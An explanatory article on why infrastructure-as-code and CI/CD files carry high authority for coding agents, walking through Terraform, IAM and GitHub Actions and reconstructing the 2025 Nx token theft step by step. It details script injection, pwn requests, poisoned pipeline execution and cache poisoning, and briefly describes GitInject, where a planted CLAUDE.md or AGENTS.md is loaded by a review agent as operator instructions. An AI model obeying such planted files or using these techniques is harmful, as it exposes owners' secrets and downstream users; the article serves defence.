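# Infrastructure-as-code and CI/CD configuration as high-authority targets for coding agents

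## What are infrastructure and pipeline files, and what happens when a change to one is merged?

Infrastructure as code (IaC) is the practice of describing servers, networks, databases and access rights in text files that a tool uses to create them. Administrators edit these files instead of clicking through a cloud provider's website. The files are stored with the product's source code, and changes to them are recorded and reviewed in the same way. Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) automates building, testing and releasing software. A file lists the steps, and a service runs them when the code changes. Developers call this sequence a pipeline.

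These files determine which machines exist, who may read which data, and which commands run unattended with the company's credentials. None of them implements a feature that a customer would notice. AI systems increasingly write them. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) point out in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* that, unlike an ordinary code edit, a change to one of these files can open a network path, grant a permission or start machines that cost money once it takes effect.

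### From an edit to a merge

A repository is a folder of files plus the record of their earlier versions. That record is made up of commits, each a saved set of changes with an author and a short message. Developers on a team usually work on a branch, a parallel line of commits, instead of committing directly to the main version. They then open a pull request (PR), which proposes adding the branch's changes to the main version. The pull request shows which lines would change, colleagues can comment on it, and automatic checks can run. Merging it makes the changes part of the main version. The repository's owners decide whether a pull request needs approval before merging.

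A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) covers five of them: GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. If someone asks an agent to add a test copy of a database, for example, it can return its work as a pull request, which a reviewer reads in the same form as one from a colleague.

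A secret is a credential, such as a password, key or token, that gives its holder access. GitHub, which hosts many of the world's repositories, stores secrets separately from the code so that developers do not have to write them into it. A role is a cloud identity with a set of permissions. A person, program or pipeline can assume a role and then act with its permissions.

Suppose, for what follows, that an online shop keeps its product code and all its configuration in one repository.

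### A Terraform resource

Of the five IaC tools that Barrak and colleagues searched GitHub for, Terraform turned up in more than four fifths of the pull requests. The company HashiCorp develops it. Terraform reaches each cloud through a provider, a plug-in that turns the text in the files into calls to that cloud's interface. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* counts thousands of providers, including ones for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Kubernetes and GitHub itself. The shop's web server might look like this:

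```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
}
```

The first line declares a resource, which is one thing that Terraform should create and manage. The type `aws_instance` means a server rented from AWS, and `web` is a label for use within the files. The second line specifies the disk image the server starts from, and the third sets the server's size.

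This text doesn't identify a particular machine. Terraform links the text to real machines in a separate record called the state. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state links a resource labeled `foo` to a real server with the identifier `i-abcd1234`. By default, Terraform writes the state to a file in the folder where it runs. HashiCorp's *State* recommends remote storage instead, and warns against keeping the file in a repository, because it can contain secrets.

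Now a developer changes `t3.small` to `t3.large` and opens a pull request. If the team uses HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, the service computes a plan and posts a link to it in the pull request. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the current condition of the real objects, comparing the files with the recorded state, and proposing actions that would make the objects match the files. Planning does not carry out these actions. Here the plan would list one server to change and none to add or destroy, which a reviewer can compare with the edit.

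Merging starts another run, because the service queues one whenever commits reach the branch it watches, as HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow* explains. This run computes a new plan, which may differ from the one the reviewer read because another pull request may have merged first or somebody may have changed the server by hand. For that reason, HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* advises teams to review the final plan too. By default, the service waits for a person with the right permission to confirm the plan before the apply step calls AWS and resizes the server. If the apply fails, the pull request keeps its passing mark, since the mark refers only to the plan.

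A team can remove the wait by turning on auto apply. With this setting, according to HashiCorp's *Configure workspace VCS connections*, a push to the main branch triggers both the plan and the apply, so nobody has to act after the merge. On the command line, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform prompts for approval unless the caller adds `-auto-approve` or supplies a saved plan, which Terraform treats as already approved. Neither route makes an exception for deletions, which are easy to write. If the developer removes the four lines above, Terraform finds a server in its state that is missing from the files and plans to destroy it.

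### A Kubernetes manifest

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, known as a cluster. It runs them in containers, packages that hold a program together with the software it depends on. Its configuration files go by the name of manifests. Here is a shortened one for the shop:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata: {name: shop}
spec:
  replicas: 3
  template:
    spec:
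      containers: [{name: web, image: "example/shop:2.4"}]
```

The first line gives the version of the Kubernetes interface that the file uses. The second makes the object a Deployment, an application that should keep running, and the third gives it a name. `spec` opens the description of the state that the shop's developers want, beginning with three copies of the program. `template` and the inner `spec` introduce the description of each copy, and the last line names the container image to run, version 2.4 of the shop. (A complete manifest also has labels that link the copies to the Deployment.)

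A merged manifest changes the cluster only after a person or a pipeline submits the file, for instance with `kubectl apply`, which has no confirmation prompt like Terraform's. The Kubernetes documentation calls the resulting object a "record of intent". Programs called controllers keep comparing that record with what is running and correct any differences without further human action. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the set temperature.

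If the merged change raises the version from 2.4 to 2.5, the Deployment controller replaces old copies with new ones at what the Kubernetes documentation calls "a controlled rate". When a copy crashes, the controller starts another from the same template. The controllers therefore also reproduce any mistake in the manifest, and an engineer who repairs one running copy by hand will lose the repair when that copy is replaced.

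### An IAM policy

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of AWS that decides who may do what. Its policies are mostly JSON documents, a plain-text format of names and values, and each consists of one or more statements:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/maria"},
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/*",
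  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent": "true"}}
}
```

The first item between the braces is the effect, which is either to allow or to deny. The principal is the identity the statement applies to, here the user Maria in the AWS account with that number. The action is reading a file from S3, Amazon's storage service. The resource is every file in the shop's invoice bucket (a bucket is S3's equivalent of a top-level folder). The condition limits the permission to sessions in which Maria has signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

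This statement would belong to a policy attached to the bucket. A policy can also be attached to a user or a role, in which case it has no principal line, because the user or role is the principal. Every role needs a trust policy, which determines who may assume the role, and a second policy, which determines what the role may do.

When a team manages its policies with Terraform, a merged edit goes through a plan and an apply, as with the server. But a new policy takes effect without a new machine or a restart, because AWS evaluates policies when an identity makes a request. Suppose the edit replaces `s3:GetObject` with `s3:*`, which stands for every action in S3. Once the new policy is in force, Maria can delete invoices as well as read them without anyone approving her request, unless another policy explicitly denies it. The plan the reviewer saw would have counted one policy to change,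 the same as for a harmless correction.

This grant goes to someone who already had some access. Other edits let an identity expand its own permissions or give an outsider access.

### A workflow file

GitHub Actions is GitHub's pipeline service, and nearly all the pipeline edits by agents in Ghaleb's data concern it. Its workflow files live in the directory `.github/workflows`. One that deploys the shop could contain these lines:

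```yaml
on: {push: {branches: [main]}}
permissions: {contents: read}
jobs:
  deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: ./deploy.sh
        env: {CLOUD_KEY: "${{ secrets.CLOUD_KEY }}"}
```

The first line sets the trigger, the event that starts the workflow, which here is new commits on the branch `main`. The second sets the permissions of a token that every job receives. The third opens the list of jobs, and the fourth names the only one, `deploy`. The fifth specifies the kind of machine the job runs on, and the sixth opens the list of steps. The only step, on the seventh line, runs a script, and the eighth line passes the script a secret, the key to the shop's cloud account. A working version would first copy the repository onto the machine.

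The runner is the machine that executes a workflow's steps in order. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, though a company can also provide its own runners. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a token that works only on the repository that holds the workflow and expires when the job ends.

Several settings determine what the token can do. GitHub says it starts with the default set by the enterprise, organization or repository, then applies the workflow's `permissions` line, then any such line in the job. If a workflow lists any permissions, the token gets only those. The shop's file lists `contents: read`, so its token can only read the repository. Changing `read` to `write` would let the job publish a release. Deleting the line would restore the default, which may be broader and which a reviewer cannot see in the file.

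According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. The eighth line of the shop's file does this and makes the key available to `deploy.sh`. The script is an ordinary file outside the workflows directory, but a change to it runs with the same key.

Merging a pull request into `main` adds commits to `main`, which starts this workflow, so merging an edit to the workflow both changes its commands and runs them. No one has to approve the run unless the shop's developers have set that up. They can store the key in a GitHub environment with required reviewers, and a job then cannot access the key until a reviewer approves. Other triggers start a workflow when someone opens a pull request, before any merge, and the choice of trigger affects whether a stranger's code can access the secrets.

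### Where application code stands

The shop's own program depends on all four files. Terraform created its server, the manifest sets its version and the number of copies, the workflow deploys it, and IAM policies determine which data it can reach. Even if a developer rewrote the entire checkout page, AWS would still block the program from reading any file that no policy lets it read. A bug in the checkout code can do serious damage, but only with permissions the program already has or can use those permissions to obtain. An edit to the policy changes those permissions for every program and person that uses the affected role, without any change to the program's source code.

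## Why can one line in these files carry more authority than application code?

A pull request displays an edit to the shop's checkout page and an edit to its access policy in the same way, as a few lines removed and a few added. Comparing what the two edits can do requires a measure that applies to both. Take a triple to be an identity, an action and a resource, such as Maria, reading, and the invoice bucket. A triple is possible if the identity can take the action on the resource. The authority of a change is the set of triples that become possible because of it:

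> authority of a change = (triples possible after it) − (triples possible before it)

The minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. The definition therefore measures new power rather than damage. A spelling correction on the checkout page has no authority in this sense, and neither does an edit that only removes permissions, even though it may well stop the shop from working.

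If a developer deletes the second-factor condition from Maria's policy, she can read the same invoices without a second factor, but the triple stays the same. To capture the change, we can count Maria with a second factor and Maria without one as two identities. The count then shows that someone who has stolen only her password has gained a triple.

Authority also includes effects that someone can cause indirectly. In a mailing-list exchange about how computer security separates permission from authority (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026), Karp gave the example of a service that updates a database. If calling the service causes the update, a person with permission to call it also has authority over the update, even with no permission on the database itself.

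### One bucket or forty

Suppose the shop has an invoice service, a program that shows customers their past invoices, and that it runs under its own role. The company's AWS account contains 40 buckets, and the role may read objects in one of them. The service now has to save files too, its requests fail with an access error, and someone gets rid of the error with this edit:

```diff
- {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/*"}
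+ {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*"}
```

The new line allows every S3 action on every resource. If a bucket and its objects count as one resource, the role had one action-resource pair before the edit. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* listed 180 actions in July 2026, of which 62 can apply to a bucket and 44 to the objects in it. Across 40 buckets, the role now has (62 + 44) × 40 = 4,240 pairs, and 4,239 of them are new.

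The figure is illustrative and would change if AWS revised the list or if one counted every object separately. It leaves out the 74 actions that concern other things, such as the account-wide setting that blocks public access. The pairs are also far from equal, since one lets the service look up a bucket's region and another lets it delete the bucket.

AWS classes nine of the 106 actions as permissions management. One of them replaces a bucket's policy, so the service could use it to give an account outside the company access to any of the 40 buckets. Some of the new pairs therefore let the service create more triples, for identities that the edit never mentions. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines permission and authority formally and distinguishes current from eventual bounds on them. In those terms, 4,240 is at best a current figure,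 because it leaves out the access that the service could later grant.

If the policy is unchanged and a developer instead deletes the line of service code that checks whether a customer has signed in, any visitor can read any invoice. That is a serious leak, but it gives each visitor only one action on one bucket. Even a bug that let a visitor run commands inside the service would not open the other 39 buckets unless the service held other credentials. After the policy edit, that same bug would give the visitor all 4,240 action-bucket pairs. The role limits what a mistake in the code can do in AWS, and the one-line policy edit raised that limit.

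### Five properties

The bucket example depends on the first of five properties, which is that some of these files set permissions. IAM policies do this, and so does a workflow's `permissions` line. With `contents: write`, every step in a job can change the repository, including steps other people wrote. Application code can grant access too, as in a program that manages user accounts, but only within the limits of the program's own role.

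The commands in these files also run under the deploy identity, the account or role a pipeline uses to change production systems. A pipeline that creates servers, databases and roles needs permission to create them, and usually to delete them, so its identity tends to have more permissions than any program it deploys. Argo CD, a tool that deploys Kubernetes manifests from a repository, by default uses a role with administrator-level rights over the cluster. Its documentation warns that an attacker with access to a repository that Argo CD trusts could affect what it deploys. So a contributor with no login for the cluster can change what runs there by getting a manifest merged. This is authority in Karp's sense, because the contributor acts through a service that has the permission.

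Review comes too late for some of these edits. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can trigger a workflow, and GitHub has used the version of the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run. Suppose a developer changes the shop's trigger from `main` to all branches and pushes the edit to her own branch. The edited workflow runs at once, and she may not have opened a pull request. If the shop stores its cloud key as an ordinary secret, the workflow runs with that key. An edit to the checkout page on the same branch doesn't reach customers until someone merges and deploys it. In June 2026, GitHub began a public preview of rules that let administrators limit who may trigger workflows and which events may start them, but the rules help only where an administrator has set them.

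Fourth, one line can weaken the checks that other changes have to pass. If a developer adds `continue-on-error: true` to the step that runs the shop's tests, the job passes even when the tests fail. That pull request gets a green mark from the check it has just disabled, and so does every later pull request. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a circular verification failure because the pull request altered the workflow that produced the mark, so the mark gives no independent assurance. One line can also weaken approvals. GitHub uses a file named CODEOWNERS to determine whose approval a change to a given path needs, and deleting a line from it can remove a reviewer from all future changes to that path. A developer can also weaken a test by editing the test file, which is ordinary code, but that edit affects one test, whereas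 the workflow edit affects all of them.

Reverting a bad merge to these files often doesn't undo the damage. If a workflow edit exposes the cloud key, a revert restores the old file, but anyone who copied the key can keep using it until the shop cancels it. In 2025, attackers stole a publishing token from the build tool Nx through a workflow. A revert also can't restore deleted data. If a developer removes the lines that describe a database and Terraform destroys it, then after the revert the database is in the files but missing from Terraform's state, so Terraform creates a new one with the old settings and no data. The shop can recover its orders only if someone kept a backup. A bug in the checkout page can also leak or delete data, but many such bugs end when the team deploys the previous version.

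### When application code carries more

An edit to application code can be more powerful than a workflow edit if the program's role is too broad. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) observes that common programming practice grants excess authority for the sake of functionality, as the invoice service's edit did. If the service has run with `s3:*` on everything since its launch, a single careless line in its code can give a stranger thousands of pairs. A reviewer who sees only that line can't tell, because the size of the risk depends on a policy in another file. One policy edit can therefore keep increasing the risk of code edits long after it was made.

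Counting triples shows how far an edit extends someone's access, but someone still has to judge how much harm that access could do. Suppose the shop's program may issue refunds through its payment provider, which is one action on one resource. A line that gets the refund amount wrong by a factor of 100 adds no triples, yet the shop may lose a great deal of money before anyone notices. An edit that grants `s3:*` on 40 empty test buckets endangers very little, even though it adds thousands of triples.

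Database migrations are harder to classify. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding or dropping a column, when a new version of the program goes live. Developers commonly keep migrations with the application code, but the pipeline often runs them under a login that can alter any table, and a revert does not restore the data in a dropped column. A migration can therefore share two of the five properties with a Terraform file while looking like application code.

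A migration that drops the orders table deserves more attention than a workflow edit that changes only a display name. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 2.3 million sets of changes to workflow files in more than 49,000 public repositories. Nearly 5 percent of the individual changes affected only the display name of a workflow, job or step.

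### How much the file path reveals

A file's path is the easiest thing to check about an edit, and many rules for reviewing changes rely on it. But checking the path misses files that the pipeline runs from elsewhere in the repository, such as the shop's `deploy.sh`, which receives the cloud key but is not a workflow file. Another is `package.json`, in which a JavaScript project lists the outside packages it needs and, optionally, scripts that run during installation. When a pipeline installs the project's packages, those scripts run on the runner. Soualhi and Suleiman, who sorted changed files mainly by path, put workflow files and Terraform files under infrastructure and gave `package.json` as an example of application configuration. That is reasonable for comparing how long different pull requests take to merge, which was their purpose, but it would be incomplete as a guide to which files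 carry authority.

AI agents have made it possible for a file to carry this authority without containing any commands. Some teams run an agent inside the pipeline to review pull requests, and the agent takes standing instructions from a text file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. *GitInject* (2026) describes how an outsider can add such a file to a pull request. The runner copies it with the rest of the branch, and the agent loads it as instructions from its operator before it looks at the proposed change. A path rule written for workflows and Terraform would classify that file as documentation.

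Flagging edits by path also produces many false alarms. In the data of Rostami Mazrae and colleagues, changes to `permissions` made up only 0.8 percent of all workflow changes, and changes to triggers 5.9 percent. More than four fifths of the permission changes were additions, and the most common workflow-level addition was `contents: read`. A line like that often narrows the token, because the default it replaces may be broader, so even an edit to `permissions` may grant no new authority.

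Changes in the remaining 93 percent can still be harmful. About 13 percent of the changes altered the commands that a step runs, and those commands run with the step's credentials. Another 22 percent changed the reference to an Action, a packaged step that somebody else may have written. Most of these were version updates, which are nearly always routine maintenance but let new code run with the job's permissions. If the new version is malicious, its author gains those triples. The study covered public repositories with at least 300 stars, and a company's private deployment workflows may change in other ways.

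For IaC, Barrak and colleagues came closer to measuring authority by estimating how often pull requests broadened effective access. They had a language model judge each pull request from its changed lines, then corrected the results with a human audit. They estimated that 9.8 percent of human pull requests broadened access, compared with 9.5 percent of those openly attributed to an AI agent and 14.2 percent of those from other accounts whose commits showed traces of one. They do not regard the difference from humans as established. The share varied widely with the purpose of the edit. Among the agents' pull requests, 24.1 percent of those that added resources to an existing module broadened permissions, compared with 1.1 percent of those that upgraded versions.

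The path thus errs in both directions, as some edits to the shop's repository illustrate:

| Edit | Flagged by a rule for workflow and IaC paths? | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a step in the workflow | Yes | Nothing new |
| Change the server from `t3.small` to `t3.large` | Yes | Nothing new, at a higher price |
| Allow the invoice service `s3:*` on everything | Yes | 4,239 new action-bucket pairs |
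| Add a command to `deploy.sh` | No | Anything the cloud key permits |
| Add an install script to `package.json` | No | Anything the installation step can reach |
| Remove the sign-in check from the invoice service | No | Any visitor can read any invoice |

File type is a fairly good guide to how much authority an edit could have, but a much weaker guide to how much a particular edit does have. That depends on the changed lines and on the permissions already in force. For access policies, software can compute part of the answer by comparing the old version with the new one. A path rule is still worth having as a first filter, because it takes almost no effort and would have flagged the invoice service's new policy. But if Barrak and colleagues are right, roughly nine in ten of the human IaC pull requests it flags won't broaden anyone's access, so a team that gives them all the same heavy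 review will spend most of that effort on harmless edits.

The missed files are the more serious problem. A team can add `deploy.sh`, `package.json` and the agents' instruction files to the rule by name, but it has to keep the list current. When a workflow starts calling another script, that script gains access to the step's credentials even though the script itself hasn't changed.

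## How does a workflow file expose secrets?

The shop's deployment workflow gives `deploy.sh` the key to the cloud account whenever someone pushes to `main`. Only colleagues can push there, so a stranger who wants the key needs another way to run commands with access to it. In August 2025 an attacker found such a way into the repository of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. Nx is installed about six million times a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the post-mortem that Nx published. Developers download Nx from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and anyone who held the team's npm token could publish a new version.

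Nx's older workflow, `publish.yml`, released the package and so had access to the npm token. Another workflow, `pr-title-validation.yml`, checked the format of pull request titles, and its file used no stored secrets. The team merged this title check on 21 August. Five days later, malicious versions of Nx were on npm because the attacker had used the title check to get the npm token. OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces Nx's advisory, which gives the timeline to the minute.

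### What a stranger's pull request can start

Anyone can propose a change to a public repository by making a fork (a personal copy), editing it and opening a pull request. Most projects want their tests to run on the change before a maintainer reviews it, which means running a stranger's code.

GitHub has two triggers for workflows that respond to pull requests. With `pull_request`, the runner takes the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, which is the version that merging would produce, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. A stranger can therefore change the workflow itself by opening a pull request. To make this safe, GitHub gives runs from forks a read-only token, withholds other secrets, and may require a maintainer's approval before the workflow runs. The stranger's code can run any command, but the machine is temporary and contains very little of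 value to an attacker.

Those limits also block harmless chores. A workflow with a read-only token can't label a pull request or comment on it, so GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020, according to Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*. This trigger takes the workflow file from the project's own repository and gives the run access to secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's reasoning is that only code the project has already accepted will run, which is sound as long as the workflow never executes anything the stranger supplied.

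Developers often break this condition on purpose because they want to test an outsider's code and the tests need a secret, such as the password to a private package registry. They use `pull_request_target` and tell the workflow to download the proposed version and test it. Downloading the files is harmless, but the next step runs test commands that the outsider may have written, with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a pwn request. Even without an obvious test command, installing the proposal's packages can run scripts. Other triggers that come with secrets, such as `issue_comment`, which responds to comments, allow the same mistake.

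Nx's pull request title check used `pull_request_target`, although reading a title requires no secrets or write access. The attacker could exploit the workflow through the title alone, without making it run code from a fork.

### A title that becomes a command

Nx's advisory shows the vulnerable step, which amounted to this line:

```yaml
- run: echo "Title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
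```

The `echo` command prints text, and the expression in double braces stands for the title. GitHub replaces the expression with the title, then passes the finished line to the shell, the program that interprets commands. Nothing in that line marks which part a stranger typed. Shell syntax allows one command to sit inside the text of another, so if the title contains a command, the shell runs it, which is called script injection. Descriptions and branch names can carry commands in the same way.

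The repair is small:

```diff
- run: echo "Title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
+ env: {PR_TITLE: "${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"}
+ run: echo "Title: $PR_TITLE"
```

Now the shell receives the same line for every pull request. It looks up the variable as it runs the line and prints the contents as plain text, whatever they are. Both versions print the same thing for an ordinary title, so a test with ordinary titles wouldn't reveal the problem. A reviewer has to know about the order of substitution to see it.

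Houwing notes that GitHub's security researchers had already described injection through titles and branch names in 2021. About six hours after Nx merged the title check, a post on X pointed out the vulnerability. Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, identifies the poster as the security researcher Adnan Khan and argues that the public explanation gave attackers a head start, though it also put pressure on Nx to fix the problem. The Nx team saw the post the next afternoon and reverted the workflow 28 minutes later. According to the OSV advisory, the team understood that a title could run commands but did not understand how those commands could compromise a secret, since the title check had none.

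### The token that the file did not mention

The title check did have one credential, the token that GitHub creates for every job. Originally, this token could read and change almost everything in the repository by default. In February 2023 GitHub made the default read-only, but only for new organizations and repositories. Nx's repository still had the original setting, Strumpflohner writes, and the title check did not restrict the token's permissions. The setting is on an administration page, so nobody reading the pull request would have seen it.

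How much the old default mattered is a little uncertain. According to the GitHub documentation quoted in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025), the job token can write under `pull_request_target` unless the workflow has a `permissions` key. Read literally, this means a read-only default would not have helped here, but both Strumpflohner and Houwing count the default among the causes. Under either reading, a `permissions` line in the workflow would have determined whether the token could write.

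Nx had protected its main branch (`master`) and other important branches, so the attacker couldn't write to them with the job token. But the attacker could still use the token to create a new branch and start other workflows, including the one that published Nx.

### From the job token to the npm token

Nx's publishing workflow included the `workflow_dispatch` trigger, which lets someone start a workflow by hand. The team used it for dry runs and for test releases of individual pull requests. Whoever starts the workflow chooses the branch, and GitHub uses that branch's versions of the workflow file and scripts. A program with a suitable token can do the same through GitHub's API.

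The npm token was a repository secret, which a workflow on any branch can use. GitHub withholds such secrets from ordinary pull requests from forks, and Nx had also restricted the publishing job to repositories owned by `nrwl`, the team's account. Both measures keep forks out, but they didn't protect against the attacker's version, which was now on a branch inside Nx's repository.

According to Strumpflohner, the attacker then created a branch in which a malicious script replaced one that the pipeline normally runs, and started `publish.yml` on that branch. The script could read the npm token because, as Houwing points out, the job had made it available to all its steps. The script then sent the token to an outside server. GitHub hides secrets in a run's logs, but code in the job can still read the secrets.

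Security researchers call this technique poisoned pipeline execution. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* lists direct, indirect and public forms, and the difference between the first two matters for Nx. In the direct form, the attacker changes the workflow file. In the indirect form, the attacker changes a file that the workflow runs, such as a build script or a test. The `pull_request` trigger lets any outsider attempt the direct form but withholds the secrets. The `pull_request_target` trigger prevents the direct form but allows the indirect one if the workflow runs files from the fork.

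Strumpflohner's post-mortem describes the theft at Nx as indirect. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reports that the malicious commit modified the workflow, which would make the theft direct. The post-mortem is the better source, and *The nx Supply Chain Attack* (veganmosfet, 2025) supports it by explaining that a job token with write access to the repository's contents still can't change workflow files. GitHub's restriction protected `publish.yml` but not the scripts it runs, and a review rule that covers only `.github/workflows` leaves the same gap. The injection that started the attack fits neither the direct nor the indirect definition, because the attacker got the title check to run a command without changing any file.

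The log entries in Nx's advisory show that a defender would have had little time to act. The malicious commit dates from 4:50 p.m. on 24 August, so the attacker had the replacement script ready before opening the pull request at 5:04. By 5:11 someone had deleted the record of the publishing run. Nobody at Nx connected these events until 27 August, when the team reviewed its audit logs.

### Why the revert did not close the hole

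This happened two days after Nx reverted the title check. At the time, GitHub ran the version of a `pull_request_target` workflow on the pull request's target branch, which the pull request's author chooses. The title check was gone from `master`, but copies remained on other branches, and Nx believes the attacker targeted one of those.

The file had been on `master` for only about 23 hours, but during that time some colleagues presumably created branches from `master` or updated existing ones, which copied the file into those branches. On 27 August the team reproduced the attack and rebuilt its outdated branches without the file. Such a clean-up can easily miss a branch. GitHub Security Lab reported two, `21.4.x` and `website-21`, that still contained the vulnerable workflow after Nx had begun requiring a second factor to publish.

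A stranger could run a vulnerable `pull_request_target` workflow left on a forgotten branch by opening a pull request against that branch. Old application code on such a branch is usually harmless because nobody deploys it. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) acknowledged that attackers had exploited workflows that maintainers thought they had fixed. Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has taken these workflows only from the default branch, whatever branch the pull request targets. Manual dispatch is different because it is meant to let users choose a branch.

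### Four hours on npm

The attacker waited two more days before using the npm token. The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. on 26 August, a user reported them on GitHub at 8:30, and a member of the team noticed at 9:58. At 10:44 npm removed the affected versions of the main packages, a little over four hours after the first one appeared. Snyk gives about 5 hours and 20 minutes, which matches the time until access was revoked in its own timeline. Two smaller packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning.

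When someone installed one of these versions, a script searched the computer for credentials and posted them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI coding tools on the machine for the search. Nx's extension for the editor VS Code exposed even people who had no Nx project, because it installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. Gooding puts the number of stolen credentials in the thousands, and an attacker later used one token stolen through Nx to take over a company's cloud environment.

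Recent genuine versions of Nx came with provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built them. The malicious versions had none, which was a warning sign from the start. But npm also installs packages without provenance, so the missing record didn't protect the victims, though it did help the investigators.

### Settings that would have broken the chain

The attacker needed each step in order to take the next, so any one of several small changes would have been enough.

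| Change | Where | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use `pull_request` instead of `pull_request_target` | Title check | The injected command gets a read-only token |
| Add `permissions: {contents: read}` | Title check | The token can't create a branch or start a workflow |
| Pass the title through a variable | Title check | The title never runs as a command |
| Remove `workflow_dispatch` | `publish.yml` | The attacker can't start the workflow on a chosen branch |
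| Keep the npm token in an environment limited to `master` | `publish.yml` and repository settings | A run on the attacker's branch can't read the npm token |

A reviewer could have asked for any of the first three in the pull request that added the title check. The team would have lost nothing, because the check didn't need write access. The fourth would have ended the team's manual test releases.

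The last change takes slightly more than one line but gives the most protection. A GitHub environment is a named set of secrets and rules, and its rules can restrict the secrets to certain branches or require a person's approval. Houwing considers environment secrets the only protection against someone who can write to any branch and dispatch a workflow. The other changes in the table each close one route, but this one still protects the secrets if the next mistake is in a different workflow or if somebody steals a colleague's password. It depends on GitHub checking the right branch name, and until December 2025, GitHub checked the rule for pull-request events against the proposed branch instead of the branch or merge commit that the run used.

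Giving the npm token only to the step that publishes, instead of to the whole job, keeps it from the other steps. But the publishing step in Nx's workflow ran a release command from the same repository, and an attacker with a branch could probably have changed that command too.

The other is to require a maintainer's approval before any workflow runs on an outsider's pull request. Nx adopted this after the attack, and Houwing thought it might have been enough to prevent it. However, GitHub lists approval among the restrictions on `pull_request` and closely related events, and describes `pull_request_target` as running with full trust. The title check may therefore have run without approval even if Nx had required it.

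Nx also replaced its stored npm token with npm's Trusted Publishers, in which the pipeline proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This alone would not stop someone who could run the publishing workflow from using it to publish, but a person must now also approve each release with a second factor.

GitHub has since changed some of its defaults. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, its standard step for copying a repository, which blocks common forms of the pwn request but would not have stopped a command in a pull request title. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a broader block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, which would have covered Nx's title check unless the team had made an exception.

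### Caches, movable tags and reused machines

A read-only token would have stopped the attacker at Nx, but running a stranger's commands with one is still unsafe. Workflows often save downloaded or compiled files in a cache so that later runs can reuse them. According to Houwing, Khan demonstrated in 2024 that even a workflow with no secrets and a read-only token can plant files in this cache, where a release workflow will pick them up. That December, attackers did much the same to Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. They began with a command hidden in a branch name. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) cites an analysis that traces the entry point to a `pull_request_target` workflow. The project's own release workflow then built two malicious versions from the poisoned cache. GitHub now gives `pull_request_target`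 runs read-only access to the default branch's cache, unless the workflow's author opts out.

An outsider may not even need a pull request to reach a workflow's secrets. Workflows commonly refer to other people's actions with a line such as `uses: actions/checkout@v4`. Here `v4` is a tag, a label that the action's maintainers move to each new release. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, points out that GitHub allows tags to be moved this way. If an attacker gains control of an action's repository and moves its tag to malicious code, every workflow that names the tag will run that code the next time it starts, with access to whatever secrets the job provides. Nothing changes in the victim's repository, so there is no change to review. The attack on the action tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 made this risk widely known.

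The defense is to name a commit by its full SHA, a long fingerprint of the commit's contents, so that different code has a different fingerprint. GitHub (2025) recommends this and lets administrators make workflows fail if they use an action without a full SHA. Houwing noticed that Nx's workflows used tags, though nothing suggests that the attacker exploited them.

Pinning has drawbacks. In 2023 the security company Chainguard showed that a commit from a fork can appear to come from the original action, so a reviewer who sees the right repository name next to a SHA can't be sure whose code it is. Pinned workflows also don't get fixes automatically. When GitHub planned to bring its safer checkout behavior to older versions in July 2026, workflows that used a tag such as `v4` were to receive the change without any edits, but someone would have to update those pinned to a SHA.

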